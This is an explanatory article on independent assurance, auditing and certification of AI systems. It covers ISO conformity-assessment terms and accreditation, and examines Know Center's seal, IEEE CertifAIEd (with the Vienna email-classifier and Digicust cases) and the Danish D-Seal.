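# Third-party assurance and certification of AI systems

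## What independent assurance of an AI system involves

In third-party assurance, a body independent of both the maker and the user examines a product or the organisation behind it. The body compares its findings with criteria stated beforehand and reports the result, sometimes as a certificate or label. The practice and its vocabulary developed around manufactured goods. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) define that vocabulary in the standard ISO/IEC 17000 (ISO, 2020).

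Independent assurance is newer and less settled for AI. *Going pro* (2025), a report from the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research institute, describes existing assurance work as fragmented and largely ad hoc. According to the Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026), an outside assessment could involve fewer conflicts of interest and a wider range of expertise than a purely internal review.

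### First, second and third parties

Suppose a company sells a program that scores loan applications. If the company's own engineers assess the program, the assessment is first-party. If a bank considering buying the program sends its own specialists to assess it, the assessment is second-party, because the bank has an interest as a user. An assessment is third-party only if the assessor is independent of the provider and has no interest as a user.

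Under these definitions, a consultant who works on the company's behalf and under its control is doing first-party work, despite being an outsider. A regulator enforcing product law for the public counts as second-party, as does a consumer group, because ISO treats both as representing users. Independence here means freedom from another organisation's control or authority, while impartiality means objectivity about the outcome of the assessment. A fee from the company under examination does not by itself make an assessor first-party, but it may well make the assessor less impartial.

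People who work on AI often use "third-party" more loosely, for anyone outside the developer. The *Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025) from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers, also applies the term to outside assessors who supplement a developer's own testing, either by designing a bespoke assessment in a specialised field or by adding capacity during a busy period. Such work can be excellent, but under ISO's definitions it would be first-party if the developer controls it.

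### Evaluation, audit, certification, accreditation

In AI research, an evaluation usually measures what a system does, and it can report a number without judging whether the system is acceptable. For example, an evaluator might run a loan-approval program on ten thousand past applications and count how often it refuses people who would have repaid. ISO's nearest term is "testing", which means determining a characteristic by a set procedure.

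In an audit, the auditor gathers information about the program or the company and judges objectively how far it meets requirements set before the audit began. If the requirement is a wrongful-refusal rate below five per cent, an evaluation that measures this rate provides one piece of the auditor's evidence.

Conformity assessment is the umbrella term for showing whether something meets specified requirements. It covers testing, auditing and certification, it may find that the requirements are not met, and the maker can do it alone. ISO calls a statement of conformity a declaration when the maker issues it and a certification when a third party does. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Artificial Intelligence Certification* (2024) gives a similar definition of certification, in which an independent body attests that an organisation, or its personnel, systems or products, meets specified objective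 standards, typically by issuing a mark or label. Even a sound certificate does not by itself give a contractual or legal guarantee.

Accreditation is a third party's formal statement that a certification body is competent, impartial and consistent in a specific kind of work. Companies sometimes call their product "accredited" when they mean certified, but in this vocabulary only the bodies that do the assessing can be accredited.

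### The chain from criteria to accreditation

A certificate comes at the end of several people's work, and a reader who trusts it is trusting all of them.

Independent assurance starts with a scheme, which sets out what kind of thing is eligible, which requirements it must meet and how to assess it. The scheme owner writes these rules but does not have to run the scheme day to day. The owner may be a government authority, a trade association or a certification body.

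Next an auditor collects evidence from the applicant. This nearly always involves sampling, since nobody can read every log or interview every employee.

The certification body then reviews whether the evidence was suitable and sufficient, decides whether the applicant has met the requirements, and issues or refuses the certificate. The auditor often works for the certification body, but the ISO standards for such bodies require someone who did not carry out the audit to make the decision. After issuing a certificate, the body repeats some of its checks (called surveillance) and can suspend or withdraw the certificate if the holder no longer meets the requirements.

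Accreditation bodies check certification bodies. The Schwartz Reisman Institute gives as examples the United Kingdom Accreditation Service, the Standards Council of Canada and the American National Standards Institute's National Accreditation Board. Certifiers are now starting to be accredited for AI. *Aprio Accredited to Certify Organizations On International AI Governance Standard* (O'Bannon, July 2026) reported that the American accounting and advisory firm Aprio had gained this kind of accreditation. Because accreditation covers a specific activity, Aprio's accreditation to certify organisations would not extend to certifying how well a particular AI product performs.

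Accreditation bodies also check one another, with no higher inspector above them. Teams from other accreditation bodies examine each one against an ISO standard, and those that pass agree to recognise each other's work across borders. Global ACI's *Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated launch unifies international accreditation organisations* (2026) announced that a single organisation had taken over this system on 1 January 2026 from two older ones, the International Laboratory Accreditation Cooperation and the International Accreditation Forum.

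Each body in the assurance chain after the scheme owner has its own standard, which depends on what the certificate covers. European Accreditation, Europe's regional accreditation association, publishes a list matching certification bodies to standards. Its Asia-Pacific counterpart, APAC (2025), gives the same pairings and adds the standard for accreditation bodies.

| Standard | Who must meet it | Edition |
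|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 17065 | Bodies that certify products, processes and services | 2012, with a revision in final draft in 2026 |
| ISO/IEC 17021-1 | Bodies that certify management systems | 2015 |
| ISO/IEC 17024 | Bodies that certify persons | 2026, replacing 2012 |
| ISO/IEC 17011 | Accreditation bodies | 2017 |

ISO/IEC 17065 sets requirements for the competence, consistent operation and impartiality of certification bodies, according to DIN, the German standards institute. ISO (2015) describes ISO/IEC 17021-1 in almost the same words. Neither standard contains a test that an AI system must pass, so a certification body can fully meet its own standard while applying a scheme with weak criteria.

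Two of the four standards are changing. The current standard for product certification is still ISO (2012), but DIN (2026) put the final draft of a successor out for comment until 28 October 2026. The new edition of the standard for certifying persons came out in March 2026, and Global ACI (2026) set a transition period ending on 31 March 2029. The new edition's rules on AI apply to certification bodies that use AI tools in their own work. These bodies must monitor and validate what the tools produce and keep the tools under human oversight.

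### What a certificate fixes

Every certificate fixes an object, criteria, a body of evidence and a scope, whether or not all of them appear on its face.

The object of a certification is the thing certified. CSIRO's *RAI Certification*, a guide from Australia's national science agency, lists the possibilities for AI: a system, a component, a development process, a developer, an operator or a whole organisation. The easiest mistake for a buyer is probably to confuse one object with another. A management-system certificate covers how a company runs its processes, such as whether it assesses risks and follows up complaints, but the company's loan program may still be poor. A personal certificate shows even less about the program, since it covers only what one engineer or auditor has demonstrated.

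The criteria are the requirements that the auditor applies. They may be as exact as a maximum error rate or as general as "the system must treat applicants fairly". The more general they are, the more the result depends on the auditor's judgement. People also disagree about who should set the criteria for AI. The Schwartz Reisman Institute report criticised early drafts of AI governance standards for leaving "responsible" development undefined, or for defining it in detail that did not necessarily match what governments and societies wanted. Its working group argued that governments should settle the objectives first, because standards committees are the wrong place to decide them. The Responsible AI Institute, which runs its own certification programme, helped to set up the working group, so the group's general enthusiasm for certification calls for some caution. Its complaint about missing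 objectives is more persuasive because it is an awkward one for a certifier to make.

Evidence is whatever the auditor relied on: documents, interviews, logs, test results or direct access to the running system. Two certificates with identical criteria can rest on very different evidence, because one auditor may have read the developer's test report while another repeated the tests.

A certificate's scope is what it covers. For the loan program, the scope might be version 3, used for car loans and run from the company's Dublin office, for the next two years. That certificate would not cover a bank's use of version 4 for mortgages.

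### Why AI strains the model

Certification works best for products that don't change after the assessment. A kettle that passes a safety test in March will be the same in June, but an AI system may not be, because its developer can retrain it, rewrite its instructions or replace the underlying model with a newer one from a supplier. Surveillance visits are meant to catch such changes, but a yearly visit is infrequent for software that changes every few weeks.

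An AI system's behaviour also depends on how it is used, and the Center for Democracy and Technology analysis points out that it is hard to foresee how people will use or misuse a system in different settings. ISO defines verification as confirming a claim about something that has already happened, such as a score on last month's test, and validation as confirming that a claim about an intended future use is plausible. A bank mostly wants to know how the program will treat next year's applicants, and last month's score is evidence of that only if those applicants resemble the ones in the test.

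Measurement is a harder problem, and more auditors would not solve it. The same analysis calls it "notoriously difficult" to build evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want them to, and finds little agreement on the key risks. People may also disagree about what counts as fair. For example, one person may want the loan program to approve men and women at equal rates, while another may want it to make equally few mistakes about each. If the two groups repay at different rates, no useful scoring program can meet both demands in full, so someone has to choose between them and the criteria should state that choice.

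Many companies may have contributed to one AI product. The Schwartz Reisman Institute noted that there is no well-developed map of who is responsible for what, so an auditor may not know which company should answer for a given claim.

That report does not treat these difficulties as fatal. It points to safety-critical software, where certification has long worked through structured risk assessment even when some hazards are unknown, and argues that the fundamentals still apply to generative AI. The comparison is limited because engineers of safety-critical software normally write down what the program should do and check the code against that, whereas nobody writes such a specification for most of what a large language model learns in training. The report's practical advice, to begin with existing work on governance, management systems and risk, is easier to accept, but it leads towards certificates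 about organisations, which provide little assurance about how the product behaves.

### Whether a control exists, and whether it works

A control is any measure meant to keep a risk down. Suppose the loan company has a rule that a human must review every refusal. An auditor can establish that this control exists by confirming that the rule is written down and that the company has named the reviewers. To learn whether it operates, the auditor has to draw a sample of refusals from the past six months and look for signs of a real review. Even then, the reviewers may be approving every refusal within seconds. To test whether the control is effective, the auditor could add some plainly wrong refusals to the queue and count how many the reviewers catch.

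American accountants make part of this distinction in their SOC 2 reports on technology suppliers. A Type 1 report covers the design of a supplier's controls at a single date. A Type 2 report also covers whether the controls operated effectively over a period, often six months or a year.

AI assurance has no equally settled convention, but *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026) comes close to one. In its framework, assessors interview the people responsible at each stage of a system's life and use a rubric, called a maturity matrix, to rate both the developer's process and the quality of the resulting system. Separate ratings are useful because the two can differ, as when a careful team builds a system that fails in use. The accountants' body ACCA takes a similar view in *AI Assessments*. According to its foreword, the work must be "more than performing checklists".

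Under ISAE 3000, the international standard for assurance work other than audits and reviews of past financial statements, accountants give either reasonable or limited assurance. Reasonable assurance is a high level of assurance, but not certainty. The accountant gathers enough evidence to reduce the risk of a wrong conclusion to an acceptably low level, then gives a positive opinion that the company complied in all material respects. For limited assurance, the accountant does less work, often relying mainly on asking questions and comparing figures, and accepts a higher risk of error. The accountant then words the conclusion negatively, saying that nothing came to their attention to suggest that the company had failed to comply.

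The level of assurance can differ between a control's existence and its operation. For example, an accountant could give reasonable assurance that a review rule exists but only limited assurance that staff follow it. Product and management-system certificates usually don't state a level of assurance. They record that the holder met the requirements, and a reader who wants to know how thorough the assessment was has to consult the scheme's rules.

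### One seal under two names

Those rules do not always use the words as ISO does. Know Center, a research company in Graz, Austria, awards a seal called "Trustworthy AI – by Know Center". The "Definitions" section in the July 2026 version of its English "audit guideline", *Trustworthy AI*, has a single entry, which makes "quality seal" and "certification" synonyms. The guideline also refers to Know Center as "the certifying body".

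The September 2026 version of Know Center's *Trustworthy AI* no longer uses the word "certification". Its only definition now says that "quality seal" is a synonym of "Seal of Quality", without explaining either term. It also renames the "audit guideline" an "assessment guideline" and calls the certifying body a "qualifying body". Know Center gives no reason for the changes, and both this version and the earlier one state that they apply from 1 April 2026.

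The underlying procedure is the same. Know Center assesses the AI system during research or prototype development, under headings that range from data protection to "digital humanism". Some entries under these headings are hard to read as requirements. The entry on economics, for example, is only a statement that more autonomous processes lead to higher productivity. The seal lasts 24 months, during which the applicant monitors itself under its own plan and confirms to Know Center that it is doing so. The applicant keeps the monitoring records for five years. In ISO's terms, these later checks are first-party.

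Neither version mentions accreditation or requires the assessment to be kept separate from any research that Know Center carries out for the applicant. The September wording is therefore more careful than July's, since it no longer claims a certification that the procedure might not support. The assessment is the same under both versions, and successful applicants receive a document called a certificate, which confirms their right to use the seal.

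## IEEE CertifAIEd: certifying the ethics of a product

Like Know Center's seal, IEEE CertifAIEd covers a single AI system, but it is better documented. The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), an international professional body that also writes technical standards, owns the scheme. An applicant argues in writing that its system is ethically sound and attaches evidence, and a certifier decides whether the argument succeeds. IEEE has published many of the criteria, but most accounts of how the scheme works in practice come from IEEE, its partners and the companies it has certified.

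### From ECPAIS to CertifAIEd

IEEE launched the programme in October 2018 as the Ethics Certification Program for Autonomous and Intelligent Systems (ECPAIS). Its founding members included the consultancy Accenture, Finland's Ministry of Finance and the City of Vienna (IEEE, 2018). Volunteers with backgrounds in law, computing, auditing and other fields wrote the criteria. By February 2020 they had finished the criteria on transparency, accountability and algorithmic bias, and IEEE invited companies and governments to try them out. Later that year IEEE applied its work on transparency, accountability and privacy to contact-tracing apps for COVID-19. Privacy became a fourth full set of criteria, and by November 2021 the programme had its present name, IEEE CertifAIEd.

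In 2022 IEEE published specifications of the criteria, which anyone may read and share. The accountability and transparency documents both carry the notice "NOT AN IEEE STANDARD". IEEE develops its standards through an open consensus process, whereas the people who produced these specifications also reviewed them.

IEEE may follow CertifAIEd with a consensus standard on a similar subject. IEEE (2024) announced a joint specification for assessing the trustworthiness of AI systems, which combined CertifAIEd with a specification from VDE, the German electrical engineering association, and a framework from the French group Positive AI. An IEEE working group approved the first draft of a standard for such assessments, P8000.1, on 22 April 2026. The group's criteria add robustness and safety to ethical themes like those of CertifAIEd, and IEEE intends them as a technical basis for certification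 schemes.

CertifAIEd has also grown. Hessami (2024), in *Ethical Assurance of Technology through Standardisation & Certification*, listed a fifth set of criteria, on responsible governance, though IEEE's current overview still lists four. IEEE now certifies individuals as well as products, trains assessors and licenses them to carry out a lighter review. IEEE's *Responsible AI for Children* (October 2026) promoted certification as a way to ensure, among other things, that AI products for children are "independently tested".

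### The four phases

Certification starts with an enquiry. According to IEEE, one or more authorised assessors meet the applicant to discuss its goals, timetable and budget and agree the scope. The developer explains what the system does, where it will run and whom it could affect.

The next step is ethical profiling, in which the assessors and the developer work through 26 ethical values, such as transparency, dignity, trust, fairness and the avoidance of discrimination. For each value, they consider specific situations in which the system might undermine or support it, and estimate how likely and severe the effects would be. For a program that scores loan applications, they might ask how often it would refuse women who would have repaid (discrimination) and what happens to a customer who is refused without being told why (dignity). The result is an "Ethical Risk and Reward Profile", and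 both sides must agree on which values are affected and on the relative size of the effects.

This profile determines which of the four sets of criteria, or suites, apply. IEEE (2021) describes them roughly as follows:

- Transparency concerns the values built into a system and how openly its makers disclose their choices.
- Accountability concerns whether people and organisations remain responsible for what the system does.
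- Algorithmic bias concerns the prevention of systematic errors that lead to unfair outcomes.
- Privacy concerns respect for the private life and public identity of individuals, groups and communities.

The profile also rates the system's impact as low, medium or high. A low-impact system must meet the smallest subset of a suite's requirements, and a medium-impact system must meet a larger one. A high-impact system, which is likely to harm people's health, safety or welfare, must meet them all. Riskier systems will usually also have to meet requirements from more suites.

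In the assessment phase, the assessor gives the applicant the resulting list of criteria, explains what the requirements mean, and comments on the evidence the applicant gathers for each criterion. The applicant then uses IEEE's template to write a "Case for Ethics", claiming that the system and its use are ethically sound and setting out the evidence criterion by criterion.

Finally, an authorised certifier independently reviews the Case for Ethics and related material. The certifier writes a report on how far the applicant has met each criterion and may suggest improvements. If the result is good enough, the certifier issues the certificate, grants the CertifAIEd mark and adds the product to IEEE's public registry.

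### What the criteria ask for

Under "human oversight" in the accountability suite, IEEE (2022) requires the applicant to show that people can oversee the system and intervene throughout its life. The applicant must also limit any harm that intervening might cause. The evidence includes a protocol for human intervention, tools that help people understand the system, and management's sign-off on the intended use and its risks. The amount of human review should be proportionate. IEEE expects review of an AI chip in a fire alarm only at design and manufacture, but of an algorithmic banking system throughout its life.

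In its bias suite, IEEE (2022) forbids an organisation to move a system to a new setting without aligning it with the new context and tuning it locally, and adds that "all guarantees and tests must be revisited". If a bank bought a loan program built for Danish customers and wanted to use it in Portugal, it would have to supply logs of the local tuning and results of tests on Portuguese data. It would also have to show that the affected communities could give feedback in their own language.

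In the transparency suite, IEEE (2022) requires that users know when they are dealing with an AI system, can opt out, and can challenge its decisions "effectively and efficiently". These requirements apply even when the system's impact is low. The listed evidence includes a notice such as a web pop-up, a way to reach a human operator and a mechanism for challenging decisions. This evidence would show that the controls exist, but not how many people had used them or how often the operator had corrected a mistake.

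By default, assessors score the evidence from 1 to 5. A score of 3, "meets baseline requirements", is the usual pass mark, though a particularly risky element may need a higher score. The overall score combines the results on more detailed goals, so a high score on one goal could hide a low score on another. Perhaps for this reason, assessors also record separately whether they have any critical findings on the mandatory requirements.

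The 2022 specifications contain only the top tier of each suite. A company can learn from them the kinds of things IEEE will ask about, but not the full list of questions.

### Vienna's email classifier

The fullest account of a CertifAIEd assessment is by Dietmar Schabus, the data scientist who developed the system it assessed at Wiener Stadtwerke. The company, owned by the City of Vienna, provides energy, transport and other public services to more than two million customers. Schabus wrote the account for IEEE's website after his company and IEEE ran a pilot together.

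Wien Energie, the group's energy supplier, receives more than 1,000 customer emails a day. Someone used to skim each one and assign it to one of about 15 categories, which determined the team that would handle it. Even at less than 30 seconds an email, the sorting took up one person's whole working day. From 2019, the company used several hundred thousand emails that its staff had already sorted by hand to develop a machine-learning system that assigns the categories. An employee still reads every email, decides what to do and writes the reply. The most obvious harm from an error is therefore a delay before the email reaches the right team.

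The assessment had five steps. Slides by Neppel, Schabus and colleagues (2022), in *KI in der öffentlichen Verwaltung*, show who led each one:

1. Wiener Stadtwerke explained the system, the training data and the effects on staff and working processes to a panel of five IEEE experts.
2. The panel considered the 26 values and rated how likely the classifier was to undermine each one in realistic situations. It judged the overall risk to be low.
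3. IEEE chose accountability as the most relevant suite. Because the risk was low, only part of that suite applied.
4. Wiener Stadtwerke supplied evidence for 43 accountability criteria in a Case for Ethics of 150 pages. The slides describe this step as "Einiges an Arbeit", quite a bit of work.
5. The panel gave feedback on how far the company had met each criterion and how it could improve, and IEEE confirmed that the case justified certification.

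Some of the 43 criteria were technical, such as error analysis, reducing false positives and "hyperparameter tuning" (choosing the settings that govern how a model learns). Others concerned the organisation, such as human authority and avoiding "inaction, delay and indifference". The top tier of the accountability suite has far fewer than 43 requirements, all of which IEEE labels high-impact, so most of Vienna's criteria must have come from the more detailed tier below. A reader who was considering the framework commented under the article to ask for the lists of 26 values and 43 criteria.

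The evidence included technical documentation, software details, screenshots, meeting minutes, strategy papers and organisation charts. Neppel and colleagues also mention results of data analysis. Schabus reports neither the scores nor the classifier's error rate. He concludes that the framework is excellent and gives enough scrutiny to protect the people affected, but he is not a disinterested judge. He had praised the programme in IEEE's announcement of February 2020, well before it certified his system, and the city that owns his employer was a founding member.

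Vienna's email project may have influenced the criteria. The sources IEEE consulted for the bias suite include a September 2019 trial report on the "Categorization of Customer e-mails". The entry names no company, but Wiener Stadtwerke started its project that year. Testing draft criteria on a real system is sensible, but if this was the same system, its later success was a weaker test of the scheme than assessing an unfamiliar product would have been.

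IEEE's announcement also overstated the result. Its headline said the City of Vienna had earned the mark, and a line below it called Vienna the first city worldwide to certify "responsible and sustainable AI Ethics implementation". The panel had assessed only one email classifier at one municipal company, for low-risk use and mainly on accountability.

### Digicust's customs software

In 2024 the German testing and certification company TÜV SÜD announced its first CertifAIEd certificate, for the Austrian start-up Digicust. Digicust sells software that automates customs clearance, where a mistake could let an unsafe product into a country. The certification process took about a year and ended in summer 2024. TÜV SÜD says the process covered technical features and ethical aspects, and that its head of AI quality, Philipp Coution, carried out the audit.

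This case is closer than Vienna's to ordinary commercial certification, because an outside firm did the assessment and the applicant was a business with a product to sell. But much less about it is public. TÜV SÜD names accountability, privacy, algorithmic bias and transparency as themes of CertifAIEd assessments, but does not give Digicust's impact level, the number of criteria or the evidence. Without those details, the year it took is little evidence of how thorough the assessment was, since the applicant could have spent long periods of it writing missing documents.

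TÜV SÜD also states that the criteria derive from IEEE 7000-2021, a standard for addressing ethical concerns during system design. This is doubtful, at least for the published version, because IEEE had completed three of the suites by February 2020.

The certificate identifies what it covers more precisely than the announcement for Vienna. It names "DEXTER IDP", version 06.2024, so a buyer can see that later versions are not covered. The certificate, signed by the managing director of IEEE's standards arm, confirms that the product complied with all applicable requirements "as detailed in the assessment report issued to the submitter", but does not list them. IEEE gives no warranty and accepts no liability in connection with the certification.

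### How far a Case for Ethics can be trusted

The applicant has an interest in the conclusion of its Case for Ethics, and it also selects the evidence. If the email classifier often misrouted messages in poor German and Wiener Stadtwerke had never looked for this problem, its minutes and organisation charts would not show it. An assessor could find it by running a few hundred such emails through the classifier and comparing the error rate with the rate for other customers' emails.

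IEEE's published accountability and bias criteria do not require the assessor to run a test of this kind. Some call for more than policies and charts, including test records, incident records, interviews with staff and business partners, and records of the system's performance before and after a correction. These can be strong evidence that a control works, but the applicant normally runs the tests and produces the records itself.

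Even the requirement against superficial compliance relies mostly on documents. The accountability suite requires applicants to avoid "rubber stamping", or "ethics washing", by having an ethics policy that they can implement and measure. The evidence it lists includes annual reports, minutes of board meetings, an ethical issues register and the name of the person responsible for the policy. A company that complied only superficially could produce most of these. The list also includes questionnaires from business partners and interested third parties, which would be harder to fake.

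Coaching adds to the problem. An assessor who explains a requirement and comments on the draft evidence helps the applicant write a better file. The product may improve too, for example if the assessor notices that nobody is responsible for handling complaints and the company appoints someone. But the finished file is weaker evidence of how the company behaves without help.

Under IEEE's process, an authorised certifier, separate from the assessor, reviews the file before issuing a certificate. This is a safeguard, because an assessor who has spent months helping an applicant may not judge the result objectively. But the certifier mainly reviews the Case for Ethics and "related material", so both the assessor and the certifier could miss an incident that the applicant left out. IEEE's description does not stop a certifier from asking for more, but it does not require any new testing. Schabus's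 account of the Vienna pilot mentions no separate certifier, and the panel that rated the classifier's risk also gave the feedback on the Case for Ethics.

A mistake in profiling would be harder for the certifier to correct. The profile depends on the developer's own description of the system, and it determines which suites apply. Vienna's panel chose only accountability, so the company did not have to answer the bias suite. That was reasonable because an employee checks the system's output with every email. For a system with less human review, the same choice could exclude the most important questions before anyone had collected evidence.

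Documents are reasonable evidence for some of this work. IEEE describes its product certification as an assessment of "ethics governance" during design and implementation, and an organisation chart is direct evidence of who is responsible for what. Independent tests would also have been expensive for an email sorter that can do little harm. Cost is a much weaker reason to skip them for high-impact systems. IEEE applies every requirement to these systems and may raise the pass mark, but the extra criteria add little assurance if the applicant still supplies nearly all the evidence.

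### The lighter mark and its price

IEEE now offers a second mark, "Assessed with IEEE CertifAIEd", for products that have had only what IEEE calls a "basic review". To award it, a person must pass a professional certification course and a master-level assessor course, then buy a licence. The assessor reviews a company's product against the CertifAIEd criteria and submits the assessment to a registry of assessed products on the company's behalf. The process IEEE describes includes no review by a separate certifier. IEEE states that these assessments "do not meet the requirements" for certification and presents them as a step towards it.

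| What the fee covers | IEEE's price in 2026 | Who pays |
|---|---|---|
| Licence to award the "Assessed with" mark | $999 a year | The assessor |
| Registry listing of an assessed product | $499 a year | The company |
| Upgrade from the "Assessed with" mark to full certification | $2,999 once, less the listing fee | The company |
| Full certification by the usual route | Depends on size and scope | The company |

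People who were already lead assessors on 1 February 2026 could get a free licence for up to a year, under an offer that ended on 1 September. The prices do not include the assessor's fee for the review. IEEE does not explain what further examination the $2,999 upgrade pays for, so readers cannot tell from the price alone how much more scrutiny a fully certified product has received.

A buyer could confuse the two marks, since both use the CertifAIEd name. IEEE makes this more likely by advertising that the lighter mark "proves company dedication to ethical AI", which a basic review by one assessor cannot do. Buyers can recognize the lighter mark by the wording "Assessed with", which does not show that a certifier has reviewed the evidence.

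## The Danish D-Seal: a label for a whole company

The D-Seal (D-mærket in Danish) is a voluntary label for companies that meet requirements on IT security and responsible use of data. One of its eight criteria covers algorithms and AI. The D-Seal applies to a whole company, unlike CertifAIEd's product mark, which applies to a single system. In *Danmarks nye mærkningsordning for it-sikkerhed og ansvarlig dataanvendelse*, a talk on behalf of the organisation that runs the scheme, Jensen (2021) said that it labels companies, not specific products or services. The Danish Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Pioneering Responsible Technology Development* likewise calls it an "organisation-wide certification".

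### From two proposals to one label

The D-Seal combines two earlier ideas. In November 2018 a Danish expert group recommended a label for data ethics. At about the same time a business council on IT security, the Virksomhedsrådet for IT-sikkerhed, proposed a security label. Its paper *En mærkningsordning for it-sikkerhed* recommended that the label be voluntary, protect against the most common security incidents and mainly serve small and medium-sized companies.

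The Danish Business Authority, a government agency, then hired the behavioural design firm /KL.7 to develop and test a prototype in four weeks. /KL.7's *Afrapportering fra sprintforløb til udvikling af prototype for ny datamærkningsordning* (2019) describes how the firm chose the criteria. The firm removed candidate criteria that largely repeated existing law, especially the EU's data protection regulation (GDPR). It then sent a survey to 36 experts in responsible data use and 20 in IT security, and dropped every criterion with an average rating below "important".

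/KL.7 also asked companies what they wanted from a label and got conflicting answers. Small businesses with little data, such as hairdressers and car mechanics, saw no use for one and would pay almost nothing. Companies that handled more data would pay, but they wanted a serious authority behind the label and more than self-checks. One of them would pay 30,000 to 50,000 kroner (about €4,000 to €6,700) if the label could replace proof that it met ISO 27001, the main international standard for information security management. /KL.7 concluded that the scheme had to be strict enough to set labelled companies apart, but easy enough to use that enough companies would join. Most of the people it consulted favoured starting with lenient criteria and tightening them later.

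The government presented the prototype on 31 October 2019. The Danish Ministry of Industry, Business and Financial Affairs' *New seal for IT-security and responsible data use is in its way* (2019) announced that the Danish Industry Foundation had granted 18 million kroner (about €2.4 million) to finish the work. The Confederation of Danish Industry, the Danish Chamber of Commerce and SMEdenmark, an association of smaller businesses, would organise the work, and the Danish Consumer Council would join the board. The ministry expected the seal to launch in the first half of 2020, but it did not launch until 22 September 2021.

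### The eight criteria

Jensen's slides list the criteria and the headings under each one:

1. **Management:** who is responsible, what data and systems the company has, how it handles risk, and its contingency plan.
2. **Awareness and safe behaviour:** training for the board, managers and staff.
3. **Technical IT security:** encryption, protection against malware, software updates, backups and logging.
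4. **Suppliers:** risk assessment of suppliers, and requirements for their security and use of data.
5. **Transparency and control of data:** information for the people whose data the company holds, their control over it, cookies and complaints.
6. **Privacy and security by design and default:** building both into products from the start.
7. **Reliable algorithms and AI.**
8. **Data ethics.**

Each criterion breaks down into narrower ones and finally into concrete actions. Under technical security, for example, the company must protect itself against malware, and one part of that requirement consists of ten actions.

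The data-ethics criterion is much more general. *Danish Labeling Program for Digital Accountability*, an account of the launch by the Danish think tank DataEthics.eu, reduces it to putting people at the centre and assessing the short-term and long-term consequences before using data. Two assessors could disagree much more easily about whether a company had put people at the centre than about whether it had installed a spam filter.

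### How a company's profile changes the requirements

The prototype sorted companies into four risk groups based on how many people they employed, what kinds of data they used and whether they used algorithms or AI. A hairdresser would be in group 1 and a large manufacturer with simple data in group 2. An AI start-up would be in group 3 because it is small but has complex data, and a telecoms company would be in group 4. Only groups 3 and 4 had to meet the criterion on algorithms.

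The launched scheme kept this approach. According to the OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI*, the number of criteria depends on a company's size, business model, use of data and IT, and impact on people. Jensen's slides set out a minimum of 17 detailed criteria for the lowest-risk type of company, covering basics such as backups, staff training and cookie information. The requirements for suppliers, privacy by design, AI and data ethics depend on what the company does. Even the lowest-risk companies must list the activities in which they use algorithms or AI, so the secretariat has at least a starting point for deciding whether the AI criterion applies.

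Every company that qualifies gets the same seal. One of the first holders was Vissevasse, a small web shop that sells posters, cards and games. A later holder, Trust Stamp, sells facial biometrics to banks and governments. It makes sense to tailor the requirements, since a poster shop has little reason to document the quality of models it does not build. But a customer cannot tell from the seal alone whether the holder had to meet any AI requirements.

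### What "reliable algorithms and AI" requires

The AI criterion has three headings in the scheme's slides from November 2021:

- **7.1:** human oversight and intervention, and transparency.
- **7.2:** the quality of data and models.
- **7.3:** implementation through the development process.

These come from several documents, including the OECD's recommendations on AI, the work of the EU's High-Level Expert Group on AI, and an ISO/IEC technical report on trustworthiness.

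The criterion was narrower in the prototype, where it was called "fair and unprejudiced algorithms". It required a company to train its algorithms on data representative of the people they served and to have a process for removing bias from automated decisions. The final headings add human oversight and the quality of the model. These additions are important because a program trained on representative data can still make many mistakes.

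Under the prototype, a company in group 3 or 4 would provide evidence by describing its procedure for countering bias, making its training data more representative, and finding and correcting gaps. The secretariat would read and approve the answer. In yearly spot checks, it would contact companies whose answers contained warning signs, such as unrepresentative data, and ask them to document what they had done about the problem.

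Under that plan, nobody outside the company would run the algorithm, and the spot checks would probably miss bias if the company's description raised no warning signs. The prototype had stricter rules for ordinary IT security, where the largest data-heavy companies had to upload documentation from an outside auditor. It also proposed a test in which members of the public would try, without help, to find, read and understand a company's privacy policy. It could have required something similar for algorithms, such as a sample of automated decisions for the secretariat to examine.

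### Self-evaluation and the secretariat

A company begins with an online tool that places it in a group and shows which criteria apply. It evaluates itself for free, and pays only if it applies for the seal and the scheme starts its own checks. The secretariat then assesses the company and decides whether to award the seal. DataEthics.eu reports that the secretariat also carries out annual checks.

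In 2021 the fee for these checks was 2,800 kroner (about €375) for a company with fewer than ten employees and 52,250 kroner (about €7,000) for one with 250 to 999. Fees for larger companies depended on their size. Small companies in a high-risk group paid more than others of their size, but got a discount on the standard fee for that group. A company with fewer than ten employees that used complex data paid at most 8,400 kroner. That would probably buy little more than a day of a specialist's time, which is short for examining both a company's IT security and its AI, unless the foundation's grant paid for more.

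Before the launch, DataEthics.eu's *Danish Companies Behind Seal For Digital Responsibility* criticised the planned scheme for having "no independent auditing or governance". The companies' own trade organisations would run the secretariat, which would do the auditing. DataEthics.eu had a representative in the government-appointed group that recommended a data-ethics seal, and had advised making both auditing and governance independent.

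The launched scheme only partly addressed this criticism. D-mærket is an independent private organisation, according to Jensen, and the secretariat checks the companies' answers. But the business associations were among its founders, and the scheme did not adopt external audits. After the launch, DataEthics.eu acknowledged that trust often requires external audits, but it called the secretariat's assessments and annual controls "a very good beginning". By then its representative, Birgitte Kofod Olsen, sat on the scheme's advisory board and had helped design the criteria on privacy by design, AI and data ethics. DataEthics.eu's earlier objection is the stronger of its two judgements, because the feature it objected to had not changed.

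The secretariat can still count as a third party because no single applicant controls it. Its impartiality is more doubtful, since business associations that want the seal to spread have an interest in more of their members obtaining it.

Take-up was modest in the first two years. The scheme's public list had 36 companies in November 2023, according to Biometric Update's *Trust Stamp wins D-seal denoting responsible biometric data use* (2023). Earlier that year, D-mærket (2023) had said it wanted people to use its mark to find digitally responsible companies, as they use Denmark's organic label for food and the Nordic Swan for the environment. But 36 holders were far too few for shoppers to see the label often enough to rely on it. The D-Seal also differs from an organic label in what it covers, because an organic label on a carton of milk concerns that milk, while the D-Seal on a website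 concerns the company behind it.

### An exam platform and a biometrics company

UNIwise, a Danish company, sells universities a digital exam platform called WISEflow. Its account of the D-Seal appears in an OECD catalogue as *D-seal for responsible use of data in international examination and assessment* (2023), though the OECD does not vet the entries. UNIwise evaluated itself, discussed its policies and procedures internally, and held a workshop to secure managers' commitment. It could reuse many documents because it already followed the principles of ISO 27001, but it had to write a formal policy on data ethics.

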